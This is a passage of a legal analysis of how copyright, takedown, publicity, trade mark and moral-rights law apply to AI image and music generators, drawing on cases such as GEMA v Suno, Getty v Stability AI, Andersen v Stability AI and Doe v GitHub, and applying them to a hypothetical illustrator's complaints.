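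The Twitter ruling is encouraging for artists, but it is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that knowledge and inaction are not enough. Both rulings came before the plaintiffs had to prove anything. An artist would be unwise to assume that an unanswered letter gives her a contributory claim. Her letter is more useful when the developer itself makes the copies, because the developer will struggle to call any later copy of the same picture an innocent mistake.

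### When takedown rules apply

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) can protect websites from liability for infringing material that they store at a user's direction. To qualify for this safe harbour, a website must remove the material promptly once it receives a valid notice or otherwise learns of the infringement. It must also have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and it cannot profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

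The artist's notice must identify her work and the file she wants removed, give her contact details, and state that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. The user can dispute the notice by sending a counter-notice. The host then normally restores the file after 10 to 14 business days, unless the artist has sued.

The safe harbour is a defence, so a host that ignores a notice doesn't automatically infringe. This matters more after Cox, in which Sotomayor warned that internet providers would have little reason to use the safe harbour if they no longer faced a realistic risk of liability. Hosts have somewhat more reason to comply than internet providers do, because they could still face claims of direct or vicarious infringement, but ignoring an artist's notice is now less risky for them.

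In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosts to provide an easy way to report illegal content. An artist should explain why the file is illegal and give its exact web address. If a careful host could tell from the notice that the file is illegal without a detailed legal examination, the host is treated as knowing about it and must act quickly to keep its protection from liability. The host must also tell the artist what it decides. Other laws, including copyright law, determine what is illegal, so a notice that puts a near copy beside the original is much stronger than one that objects to a general likeness.

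These rules were designed for files from users, but an output comes from the developer's own system. The Munich court denied Suno the Digital Services Act's protection for hosts because it considered the outputs Suno's own information. In the United States, a developer might argue that it stored a picture in a public gallery at a user's direction. Even if a court agreed, the safe harbour would cover storing the picture, not generating it. A developer should accept complaints about outputs through the same form as other takedown requests, since this is convenient for everyone, but it shouldn't assume that deleting the picture ends its liability.

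An adapter made and uploaded by a user fits the takedown rules much better, because the site didn't choose the training pictures or make the file. The person who reports it still has to explain what it infringes, and imitating a style is not enough. The user may have infringed copyright by copying an illustrator's pictures to train the adapter, but the finished file isn't necessarily a copy of them.

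In 2024 China's Hangzhou Internet Court found a platform liable for contributing to infringement after users made and shared adapters there for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The decision would be less useful to an artist whose imitators draw new characters in her style, because the character of Ultraman is protected expression.

After Cox, an artist in the United States might compare an adapter to NVIDIA's scripts and argue that the adapter has no lawful use. This argument could work for an adapter that does little except reproduce particular pictures. It would probably fail for one that generates new scenes in an artist's style, because those scenes may be lawful. The comparison is also harder to make against a hosting site, because NVIDIA allegedly supplied its scripts itself, while a hosting site only stores what its users have made.

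### Whether a trained model contains copies

If a model contains a copy of a picture, the developer may infringe whenever it copies the model to another server, even if nobody asks for the picture. A London court and a Munich court reached apparently opposite conclusions about this, though they had different evidence and applied different laws.

By the end of the London trial in 2025, Getty Images had dropped its main copyright claims against Stability AI, including the one about outputs. Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures, which gave Getty much of what it had wanted from that claim. Getty still argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the United Kingdom. It said the model qualified because training it there would have infringed copyright.

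Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument in November 2025. On the evidence, the model's weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The judge did not accept that a model could be an infringing copy just because training had involved copying. She gave Getty permission to appeal and described the issue as one on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" (Chambers, *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*). The appeal was still pending in 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*).

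The Munich court first found copies inside a model in GEMA's case against OpenAI, which concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* reports that OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. The Suno judgment of 31 July 2026 applies the same approach to music and explains the evidence in detail.

GEMA sued Suno over six compositions, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Suno agreed that it had trained on recordings of all six. When GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a broad style such as "Latino Pop", Suno generated tunes that the judges recognised as the originals. Munich Regional Court I (2026) defined memorisation as a transfer of at least part of a work's content into the model, beyond information such as patterns and correlations. It found that chance could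 not explain the match, because the songs were too long and complex and the outputs too similar to them.

Suno objected that its model was far too small to store all its training data. The court considered this irrelevant because GEMA had to prove only that the model had memorised six songs. Stability could make the same objection about Stable Diffusion, but a model with very little storage per picture on average could still keep a few pictures in some detail and almost nothing of the rest.

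Suno also argued that its weights contained statistical patterns, not copies. The court replied that EU law covers copying in any form. It pointed out that an MP3 file is still a copy even though it leaves out part of the recording, and that some image files scatter a picture's information throughout the file. In the same way, a song can be present in a model even if nobody can say which numbers represent it. It was enough that people could use the generator to hear the song again.

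The weakest part of the evidence may be the number of attempts. GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for one song and 124 times for another, then chose the outputs that showed the infringement most clearly. Morrison Foerster expects the prompts to be a focus of any appeal. Choosing the best of 176 results makes the likeness look more typical than it is, but it doesn't explain how the model produced the right tune at all, and "Mambo No. 5" took only four attempts. GEMA did lose one of its alternative claims because of the repetition. SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) reports that the court was not satisfied that the public could get the songs whenever it wanted, since some took so many tries.

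The court also refused to apply the text and data mining exception to the memorised songs. In its view, the exception allows copies that prepare works for analysis, but not copies that remain in the model afterwards. So a developer might lawfully copy a picture for training because the artist never reserved their rights, and still infringe if the finished model memorises it.

The Munich judges applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States, and rejected Suno's fair use defence. They emphasised that Suno's outputs resembled the originals, which the authors who sued Anthropic and Meta had not shown in their cases. American courts don't have to follow the Munich judges' reading of fair use. According to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026), the court could hear this part of the case only because a German statute specifically lets collecting societies bring related claims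 together. An individual illustrator could not use that rule, but a collecting society that represents visual artists might be able to.

Much of what the two courts decided is compatible. Getty had no evidence that the weights stored its photographs, and it argued that it didn't need any. GEMA chose six songs and showed that the model could reproduce them. A model might therefore contain copies of a few heavily repeated works and nothing recognisable from most of the others. The courts still differ in their approach to evidence. The Munich court treats the ability to produce a work as strong evidence that the model contains it, while a British court might want something closer to a stored file.

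A model can imitate a style without memorising any one picture, so style imitation does not prove copying under either approach. To use the Munich reasoning, an artist would have to match an output to a particular work.

In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt. Judge Orrick's 2024 order lists their claim that DeviantArt directly infringed copyright by copying a model and building it into its own generator. If a court accepts that the model contains protected pictures, companies that only download and use it could be liable too.

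### What a court can order

The Munich court ordered Suno to stop copying the six works in the United States to train a music model, storing them in a model in Germany, offering the public in Germany a model or app that contains them, and producing altered versions of them like those in evidence. Suno faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judgment is not final, but GEMA can enforce each of these prohibitions during an appeal if it puts up €150,000 as security.

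The order covers only six works and does not require Suno to destroy its models, but Suno could still find it difficult to comply. Blocking the outputs would not remove the copies that the court found inside the models. Moving the models to servers outside Germany wouldn't be enough, because Suno must not offer them to people in Germany. Suno could withdraw those versions from Germany, train new ones without the songs, or pay for a licence. It could also try to edit the models, although concept erasure may leave traces of a work behind. An order about six songs can therefore give a copyright owner considerable bargaining power over an entire product.

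American courts can also issue injunctions, but a copyright owner doesn't get one automatically after winning. She must show irreparable harm that money cannot adequately compensate for, and the court considers the hardship to each side and the public interest. A judge might let a developer keep offering the model but order it to filter out near copies of her pictures.

Under 17 U.S.C. 503, a court can take the more drastic step of ordering the destruction of infringing copies at the end of a case. The order can also cover "plates, molds, matrices, masters, tapes, film negatives, or other articles" that could be used to reproduce them. Even if a court decided that a model was not itself a copy, an artist could argue that it was one of these "other articles," much like a printing plate.

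The comparison is imperfect because a plate normally prints one picture, whereas an image generator can produce many different lawful ones. Under the statute, a court "may" order destruction or another reasonable disposition, so the judge can choose something less severe. Destroying a model trained on two billion pictures because it memorised three of them would probably seem excessive if a filter or a new version could solve the problem. The case for destruction is stronger for a small model that has little use except to reproduce one artist's pictures.

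No court appears to have ordered a company to destroy or retrain a generative model for copyright infringement. The New York Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models when it sued in 2023, but that case has not reached the question of remedies. The Bartz settlement required Anthropic to destroy pirated files, not its models.

Regulators have made companies delete other kinds of models. In a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the photo storage company Everalbum agreed to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The commission had alleged that Everalbum misled those users about facial recognition. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from personal data that it had allegedly collected from children without proper parental consent.

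These examples show that deletion can be a practical remedy, but they are weak evidence of what a copyright judge would do. Both companies agreed to the orders in settlements, and the cases concerned privacy and deception. Deleting a model is also easier to justify when all the data behind a particular feature came from the affected users than when an illustrator contributed 400 pictures out of billions.

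### Output A and the adapter

The illustrator has a strong complaint about output A because the output nearly copies one of her pictures. The developer should delete it from its servers and any public gallery, and add a filter against further near copies of that picture. It should do so even though Cox limits contributory liability, since a court might well decide that the developer itself made the copy.

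The developer should also find out how the user got output A. If the user uploaded the illustrator's picture and asked for small changes, the output is weak evidence of what the model contains. If the user typed only a short description, the model may have memorised the picture. The developer can test this by entering the original caption many times, without the picture, and checking how often the model produces a near copy. It should keep the results, because a court may want to see them.

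If the model memorised the picture, a court that followed the Munich approach could treat the model itself as an infringing copy wherever the developer stores it in the European Union. This could apply even to one of the 150 pictures that the developer copied in 2022, before the illustrator reserved her rights. A French court would not have to follow the Munich judges, and the Court of Justice has not yet settled whether memorisation counts as copying. The developer could reduce the risk by training its next model without the picture and replacing the current model in Europe when the new one is ready. Destroying the current model immediately over one picture would be hard to justify, at least if the filter works.

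The developer first has to check where the adapter file is hosted. If it is on the developer's own sharing site, the illustrator can use the site's takedown procedure. If another company hosts it, she has to complain to that company, and the developer can do little except tell her that.

The artist's notice should include evidence of copying as well as a link and a complaint that the adapter imitates her style. She could prompt the adapter with short descriptions of her pictures and send the closest results alongside the originals. Near copies may be fairly likely, because people often train an adapter on a few pictures repeated many times, and repetition is a common cause of memorisation. If she finds near copies, the host should remove the file in both the United States and the European Union. If the adapter produces only new scenes in her style, her copyright complaint is weak, and she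 will have to rely on the site's own rules or on her rights in the name attached to the file.

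## Checking uses of the artist's name, signature and voice

An adapter that produces only new scenes may not infringe copyright, but the user who made it also attached the illustrator's name. Names are protected by laws other than copyright, and a person can rely on those laws even if nobody copied a picture. How they apply depends largely on where the name appears. A user can type it into a request, the developer can put it in an advertisement, or the model can draw it in the corner of a picture.

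### What the right of publicity covers

California has one of the most developed versions of the right of publicity. Under its common law, a person must show that someone used her identity to their own advantage, without her consent, and harmed her by doing so. A separate statute covers anyone who knowingly uses another person's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" on products or in advertising. It does not mention artistic style. The person whose identity was used can claim $750 or her actual losses, whichever is higher, plus the profits from the use.

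Other states have different rules. New York gives living people only a statutory right, limited to uses for advertising or trade. Pennsylvania's statute protects people whose name or likeness has commercial value, which a little-known illustrator might struggle to prove. It can also be unclear which law applies to a foreigner. New York courts tend to apply the law of the place where the person lives, so a court there might apply French law for the illustrator in Lyon.

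The right of publicity has to leave room for free speech, or celebrities could use it to suppress biographies and cartoons. In 2001 the California Supreme Court considered whether an artist who sold T-shirts printed with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy act, had transformed their likenesses into something of his own. It decided that he had only drawn them skilfully. DeviantArt raised a similar defence in Andersen, arguing that its generator's outputs transform the artists' works. Fenwick's *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* reports that Judge Orrick postponed the question until the parties had submitted evidence. The test suits this dispute poorly, because a new harbour scene in an artist's style doesn't portray the artist.

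Copyright law can also defeat a publicity claim, because the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that are really copyright claims under another name, a rule lawyers call pre-emption. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California applied this rule to former college basketball players who objected when a website sold photographs of them playing. They lost because they objected to the distribution of the photographs themselves, not to someone using the photographs to advertise something else. An artist who asserts a publicity right against pictures in her style has much the same problem, unlike one who objects to her name in an advertisement.

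The artists in Andersen originally brought publicity claims over their names and over pictures "in the style" of their work. Orrick dismissed those claims against all three platforms in October 2023, according to Managing IP's *AI platforms score early win in copyright class action*. The complaint gave no specific facts showing that any of the companies had used the three artists' names to advertise or sell its product.

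### Why courts protect a singer's voice but not a painter's manner

In 1985 an advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a Ford commercial. Her agent refused, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had a licence for the song and didn't use Midler's name or picture, but in Midler v. Ford (1988) a federal appeals court let her sue. It held that advertisers take something that isn't theirs when they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

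Tom Waits, who publicly refused to do commercials, won a similar case against Frito-Lay in 1992. The company's agency had modelled a Doritos commercial on one of his songs and hired a singer who could reproduce his gravelly voice. The defendants said they had copied Waits's style but not his voice. The jury didn't accept this, and the appeals court upheld more than $2 million in damages.

A painter could argue that her manner identifies her as a voice identifies a singer. California courts don't always require a name, face or voice to identify someone. In White v. Samsung, also from 1992, the court let the television presenter Vanna White sue over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig and gown beside a game-show board. If a robot can evoke White, an advertisement drawn in a famous illustrator's manner might evoke the illustrator.

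Courts have not gone that far, and pre-emption seems the best explanation. The Midler court observed that nobody can copyright a voice, so protecting it did not conflict with copyright law. Pictures do fall under copyright law, which by design leaves their style free for others to use, and a state-law right in style would take that freedom away. Another possible reason is that Midler's case was about advertising, whereas most people who generate a picture want the picture itself. The court also called a voice "as distinctive and personal as a face", and a manner of drawing is further from the body, but this reason is not very convincing because singers train their voices and Waits's growl is partly a choice.

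An artist would have the best chance of extending Midler to visual style if she had turned down a company's advertising job and the company had then used a generator to imitate her. Even then, her style would have to be so well known that viewers thought she had drawn the advertisement. A false endorsement claim might give her the same protection without creating a right in style.

### Laws on cloned voices and faces

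Courts and legislatures have recently extended protection for voices to AI clones. In Lehrman v. Lovo, two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, say they made recordings for anonymous clients who promised to use them only for limited purposes, such as research. The AI company Lovo allegedly sold clones of their voices to its subscribers under invented names. In July 2025 a federal judge let their claims under New York's publicity statute continue, because he thought the statute could cover a digital clone as well as a recording. He dismissed their claim that the clones infringed copyright in the recordings, since that copyright doesn't prevent anyone from imitating the sounds. He also dismissed their Lanham Act claims. The ruling does not cover visual style. Copyright lets people imitate both a recorded voice and a painter's style, but of the two, New York's publicity statute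 protects only the voice.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, expressly protects a person's voice against simulation. It also covers people who distribute a tool whose primary purpose is to produce someone's photograph, voice or likeness without permission, which could include an adapter built to generate a particular singer's voice. The act doesn't cover visual style, so it wouldn't apply to an adapter that imitates an illustrator's line and palette.

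The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right across the United States. People and companies would be liable if they produced or distributed an unauthorised digital replica of someone's voice or visual likeness (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). "Visual likeness" means a person's appearance, so the bill doesn't cover the look of an artist's pictures. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

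Denmark's government took a different approach in 2025, proposing an amendment to the copyright act with a planned start date of 31 March 2026. The amendment would let people object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice, and let performers object to realistic imitations of their performances. It would make exceptions for satire and parody. It also wouldn't cover visual style, because an illustrator's pictures are neither her physical features nor a performance.

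### The Lanham Act claims against Midjourney

After Orrick dismissed their publicity claims, the artists in Andersen turned to the Lanham Act, the main federal law on trade marks and unfair competition. A false endorsement claim under the act doesn't require a registered trade mark, but the artists must show that consumers are likely to be confused.

The plaintiffs' evidence includes a list of 4,700 artists whose styles Midjourney's image generator could allegedly reproduce. Midjourney's chief executive posted the list on Discord, the chat platform where the generator operates. The Fashion Law's *Snapshot* reports that some of the plaintiffs say their names were on it. Midjourney also had a showcase site for users' pictures, some of which incorporated the plaintiffs' names, according to Loeb & Loeb (2024).

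According to The Fashion Law's *Artists v. AI*, the companies replied that mentioning artists as possible prompts isn't an explicit statement that the artists endorse the product. In August 2024 Orrick allowed the claim to continue anyway, because the list and the showcase together might mislead a reasonable consumer.

Orrick also allowed a claim about trade dress, meaning a product's overall look when buyers treat it as a sign of who made it, such as the shape of a Coca-Cola bottle. The artists say that Midjourney profits from imitations of the recurring visual features of their work. Midjourney objected that some of these features were too broad to protect. Orrick agreed that the artists had no rights over "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024). But he wanted to consider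 all the features together, along with Midjourney's use of the artists' names and of CLIP, a model that connects words with pictures. He later refused Midjourney's request to clarify or reconsider this part of his decision, in the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Clarification or Reconsideration* (2024).

Trade dress is the closest the artists come to claiming a style as such. In 1992 a federal court in New York relied on it to temporarily stop a company from selling paintings that resembled Itzchak Tarkay's pictures of women in cafés. But in 2000 the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win by requiring proof that the public associates a product's design with a single source. A painter might need a survey showing that buyers associate the look with her. Someone as recognisable as Tarkay might manage this, but most working illustrators probably could not.

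The artists still have to prove most of the false endorsement claim. They need evidence that potential customers saw the list or the showcase and thought the artists had approved. Midjourney can argue that nobody would read a list of 4,700 names as a list of endorsements. A business may also use someone's name to refer to that person if it uses no more of the name than it needs and doesn't suggest approval. The artists' best answer may be that customers who saw living artists' names on an official list could assume that Midjourney had paid for licences.

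The parties have also argued about whether Midjourney's training data is relevant to these claims, according to a summary of a June 2025 evidence dispute in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*. The data seems largely irrelevant to endorsement, since customers don't see it. What they saw in Midjourney's publicity matters much more.

### When a generator leaves the artist's name off

Some plaintiffs object that their names are missing. Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects copyright management information, which includes a work's title, its author's name and its terms of use. Section 1202(b) prohibits intentionally removing or altering this information without permission, and distributing works knowing that someone has removed it. In a civil case, the defendant must at least have had reason to know that the removal, alteration or distribution would encourage, enable or hide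 infringement.

Section 1202 claims appeal to artists because a court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation, and many courts don't require the artist to have registered the work. The Lyon illustrator could therefore try bringing one over the 340 pictures she didn't register in time.

Doe v. GitHub, decided on 16 September 2026, makes this considerably harder for claims about outputs. Programmers who had published code on GitHub under licences that required credit sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because the coding tools Copilot and Codex could reproduce their code without the names and licence terms. Their complaint included examples they called "essentially verbatim". In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) wrote for the federal appeals court covering California that the tools had created new works that never contained this information, rather than removing it from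 existing copies.

The court did not rule out every claim about an output. According to CCIA, a technology industry group that had supported the companies in court, a close resemblance can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the information (*Doe v. Github*, 2026). But an artist needs some facts about the removal itself, because a picture that looks like hers and has no signature isn't enough.

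The decision also conflicts with the broader reading of section 1202 in *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026), under which anyone who copies a work must copy its management information too. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) welcomes the ruling on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had also filed a brief. The court's reading fits the words "remove or alter" better. But "new work" is an odd description of an output that repeats someone's code almost word for word, and an artist whose picture a model has memorised could reasonably object to that description.

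The ruling may also end the Andersen artists' hopes of reviving their own removal claims. Mondaq reports that Orrick dismissed those claims because he read the law as requiring an identical copy, and that the artists left them out of their next complaint while the GitHub appeal was pending. Stability AI already cites the ruling in its dispute with EVOX, a car photography company, arguing that creating a new image without EVOX's watermark does not count as removing the watermark.

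The court refused to consider whether the developers had removed information while preparing the training data, because the programmers had forfeited that argument. In August 2026 Judge Charles Breyer considered a similar argument in a lawsuit by Austin Beaulier, a 3D artist, against Meta. Beaulier had published digital models on the site Sketchfab with a "NoAI" tag, a machine-readable label against AI training. He alleged that Meta downloaded them and lost his name, the licence terms and the tag when it converted them into training material.

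Breyer accepted that the tag was copyright management information and that Beaulier had adequately alleged its removal. Loeb & Loeb's *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) explains why he still dismissed the case. Meta had converted all the files in the same way to make them usable, so the loss of the tag looked like a side effect rather than an intentional removal. Meta had also used the converted files only internally, which didn't count as distributing them. MLex's *Meta wins dismissal of AI training copyright suit, but amendment permitted* (2026) reports that Beaulier had 21 days to amend his claims.

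Under this reading of "intentional", a company that strips the names from millions of files in bulk may be safer than one that removes a single artist's name by hand. Beaulier could do better with evidence that Meta chose a conversion process because it would delete the tags. Even then, fair use could defeat the claim. Barry Sookman (2025) explains that Judge Chhabria rejected the authors' removal claim in Kadrey because he had already found Meta's copying to be fair use.

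A New York court has been more receptive to claims that developers removed copyright management information. In December 2025 Judge Stein let the publisher Ziff Davis pursue a claim that OpenAI had done so intentionally, according to another 2025 post by Barry Sookman. In the same ruling, he held that ignoring a robots.txt file is not the same as breaking a technical lock under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. An artist who opts out in that file therefore can't easily use the Act to enforce her choice.

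### The name-blocking request and output C

The Lyon illustrator asked the developer to block her name. American law doesn't clearly require developers to stop users from typing an artist's name. In 2013 a Wisconsin appeals court held that a law firm had not used two rival lawyers' names, within the meaning of the state's publicity law, by paying a search engine to show its advertisements to people who searched for them. A prompt is similar because only the user types the name and the public may never see it. The illustrator could answer that her name works inside the developer's product because the developer trained the model on captions containing it. A California court might accept that as a use "in" a product, but doing so would be a new step.

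The developer has a much clearer duty to keep the artist's name out of its marketing. It should remove her name from any advertisement, style menu or list of suggested prompts unless she has agreed to appear there. It should also check its public gallery, because a user's prompt can become part of the marketing if the developer displays it beside an attractive picture. The developer can do all of this without blocking her name in private requests.

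The adapter is a harder case because a user chose its title. "In the style of" followed by her name may accurately describe the file, while "official" or "approved by" would be misleading. The site that hosts it may also have a defence under Section 230, the American law that protects websites from many claims over users' posts. The law makes an exception for intellectual property. The federal appeals court covering California has limited this exception to federal rights, but the one covering Pennsylvania has applied it to a state right of publicity, so the outcome could depend on which court hears her claim. To avoid the problem, a host can require users to rename such files.

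Output C puts her signature on a picture she didn't make. California's statute specifically covers signatures on products, so she has a better argument here than with a prompt. Because the signature is garbled, she would have to show that people can still recognise it as hers, as they could recognise Brendan Loper's name in "BLOPER". She would also have to prove that the developer used it knowingly. Before her letter, the developer could say that its model had produced the signature without anyone noticing. If the developer keeps displaying or selling output C after receiving the letter, that defence is much weaker.

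A false endorsement claim would depend on how people encounter the picture. Someone who has just generated output C knows that the illustrator didn't draw it, but someone who sees it in the developer's gallery may not. Trade mark law might also help. *Defending Your Art From AI Mimicry* (Akhlaghi, 2025) suggests that an artist could protect a distinctive signature as a mark, and Getty had some limited success in London over outputs that reproduced its watermarks. In the Ziff Davis case, Stein also allowed a claim that OpenAI had weakened famous marks by putting them on material their owner hadn't produced. An illustrator is unlikely to be able to use that theory, because it requires a mark that is famous among the general American public.

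Section 1202 probably won't help with output C. Nobody removed her name from an existing copy, and the picture has a signature it shouldn't have. Another part of the section prohibits false copyright management information, but only if the defendant provides it knowingly and intends to encourage or conceal infringement. If output C borrows only her style, it doesn't infringe, so there is no infringement to conceal.

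The developer should still take output C down or remove the signature from its copy. Removing the false signature doesn't deprive the artist of credit, because she didn't make the picture. Removing it also deals with most of the American claims based on her identity, though French law may treat the false attribution as a breach of her moral rights. The scene can remain if it copies only her style. The developer should also test whether other requests produce her signature, with and without her name in the prompt. If they do, it needs to fix the model or filter out the signature, because deleting one picture won't stop the model from adding her signature to others.

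## Checking the artist's moral rights

An illustrator's moral rights cover some complaints about the use of her name, such as a false signature, and some about what a generator does with her pictures. In many countries she keeps these rights after selling her copyright, and she doesn't have to prove that she lost a commission. But moral rights apply to specific works, so they are hard to use against someone who imitated only her style.

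### What the Berne Convention requires

Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, sets the international minimum for moral rights. In the text published by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, the article gives authors two rights. The right of attribution lets an author "claim authorship of the work". The right of integrity lets her object to any distortion, mutilation or other modification of the work, or "other derogatory action" in relation to it, that would harm her honour or reputation.

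Both rights survive a transfer of the economic rights. After the author's death, they must generally last at least as long as the economic rights. Article 6bis leaves remedies to each country and doesn't mention waiver. It also doesn't include a right to deny having made something, although several countries have added one. The Convention lets foreign authors claim the same rights as local ones, so a French illustrator can use British law if a picture reaches the public in Britain.

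| Country | What the law protects | How long | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Credit and respect for the work | Forever | No general waiver |
| Germany | Credit; freedom from distortion, after a weighing of interests | 70 years after death | The author can agree to particular changes but cannot give up the core |
| United Kingdom | Credit, if the author has asserted the right; freedom from derogatory treatment; freedom from false attribution | Until copyright expires; 20 years after death for false attribution | Yes, in signed writing |
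| Japan | Credit; freedom from changes against the author's will | The author's life, with some protection afterwards | Not transferable; contracts often include a promise not to use the rights |
| United States (VARA) | Credit and integrity for originals and small signed editions | The author's life, for works made since June 1991 | Yes, in signed writing that names the work and the uses |

France gives authors the strongest rights of the five. An author has a right to respect for "his name, his capacity and his work", as translated in French Business Law's *Article L121-1 of the French Intellectual Property Code*, and this right passes to the author's heirs. An illustrator can't sign it away in a website's terms of service. A French ruling summarised in *No Moral Rights for Companies* (2017) held that a company can't acquire it through an employment contract either.

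Breaching the right can be a crime. CMS's *La contrefaçon de sculptures de Rodin sanctionnée pénalement* describes a man who made bronzes from moulds of existing casts of Rodin's sculptures and offered them as originals. Copying a sculpture this way changes its dimensions, and the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, held that altering a work without the author's permission can be criminal infringement.

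In *Le droit moral, ultime rempart des créateurs*, the composer Petitgirard complains that French courts now sometimes weigh the integrity right against other people's freedom of creation. In 2017, for example, the Cour de cassation set aside a ban on recordings of a production of Poulenc's *Dialogues des Carmélites* that had changed the opera's ending, partly because the lower court had not considered the director's freedom. German law requires similar weighing, since an author can prohibit a distortion only if it could endanger her legitimate interests in the work.

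Under British law, nobody can infringe an artist's right to credit until she has asserted it, usually in a signed document. She can also object to derogatory treatment of her work, meaning treatment that distorts or mutilates it or otherwise harms her honour or reputation. Her own distress may not be enough. In 1995 the cartoonist Bill Tidy objected to a book that had printed his dinosaur cartoons at a fraction of their size. The judge refused to rule for Tidy without a trial because he wanted evidence of how the public would see the shrunken drawings. In Japan, an author can object to changes made against her will even if they don't harm her reputation.

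The American statute, the Visual Artists Rights Act (VARA), covers paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and photographs taken for exhibition. The work must exist as a single original or in a signed and numbered edition of no more than 200. VARA excludes books, magazines and electronic publications, so it doesn't protect pictures in an online portfolio, even if the drawings on paper would qualify. Bambauer and Woods (2026), in *AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights*, report a consensus that VARA falls short of what the Berne Convention requires. They expect attempts to create moral rights against AI imitation to fail in the United States because Congress and the courts have long resisted such rights. They advise reformers to talk about lost money and to use trade mark law, which is roughly what the artists suing Midjourney did with their false endorsement claims.

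### Training without credit

Attribution rights usually apply when someone presents a work to the public, which is a difficulty for artists who argue that a developer owes them credit for training a model on their pictures. In the United Kingdom, an artist's right to credit covers commercial publication, public exhibition and communication to the public, so it doesn't cover a private training copy. French law is worded more broadly, but the artist would still have to explain where her name should have appeared, since nobody looks at the picture during training.

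The artist has no better claim over an output that borrows only her style, because it doesn't show the public any of her work. The Berne Convention requires people who quote a work to name its author, but a new drawing of a harbour in her style isn't a quotation, because it doesn't repeat any part of her work. Putting her name beside the drawing could even do harm, because viewers might think she drew it.

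Developers would also find it hard to decide whom to credit. Yavuz (2026), in *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, describes a study by two MIT researchers on how difficult it may be to connect a generated image definitively to any specific source material. A developer could list everyone in its training data, but such a long list would not show who had influenced a particular picture.

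An artist's claim to credit becomes plausible when the public sees an actual work. A developer might publish its training pictures as a gallery without the artists' names, or its generator might produce a near copy without credit. Even then, American law offers little help. In Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox (2003), a company had edited and sold footage from an old Fox television series without mentioning Fox. The copyright had expired, and the Supreme Court refused to let Fox use trade mark law to get the credit that copyright law no longer gave it.

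### Distorted and offensive outputs

People can use a generator to imitate an artist's style in images she finds repugnant, such as propaganda or pornography. This is a serious complaint, but the integrity right protects a work from harmful treatment, and a new image does not alter any of her pictures. The Convention's phrase "other derogatory action" could cover displaying a picture in a degrading setting, but the action must still relate to a particular work.

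An artist's moral rights can apply when someone alters a picture she made. The News International's *Dutch court artist compensated over AI-manipulated sketches* (2026) reports that a Dutch member of parliament for the far-right Party for Freedom used AI to manipulate a drawing by the court artist Petra Urban. The party's branch in Noord-Brabant put the result in a video on Instagram and Facebook. Urban reportedly received damages. The report mentions no court ruling, and Urban also complained that nobody had asked her permission, so the payment may have been for the copying as much as for the changes.

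SpicyIP's *Raanjhanaa on the Big Screen (Again)* (2025) describes a dispute in India over a plan by the film company Eros International to re-release *Raanjhanaa* with a new AI-generated ending. The director, Aanand L. Rai, called this "artistic vandalism", while Eros, which holds the copyright, relied on waivers of moral rights in its contracts. A French author could ignore a general waiver of that kind, but a British author who had signed one might have no claim.

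A model's slightly garbled copy of a picture may distort the work, but the more the model changes the picture, the less of the original remains to recognise. After enough changes, the output is a different picture. A viewer can both recognise the work and see the damage only within a narrow range of changes.

An output in that range will often infringe copyright anyway. In GEMA's case against OpenAI, ChatGPT had returned altered versions of song lyrics. The Munich Regional Court did not decide whether the alterations also distorted the lyrics, because it had already prohibited the outputs as unauthorised copies (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). The integrity right matters more to an artist who has sold her copyright, or who faces a developer with a copyright exception. EU law has not harmonised moral rights, so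 even a successful pastiche defence might not defeat a French integrity claim.

### Outputs passed off as the artist's own

Anyone who sells a generated picture as an artist's own falsely attributes it to her, whether or not the picture copies a work. Some countries treat false attribution as a wrong separate from copying. The British right against it covers any statement, express or implied, that a person made a work she didn't make, and she doesn't have to assert the right first. In Japan, distributing copies of a work under the real name of someone who didn't create it can be a crime.

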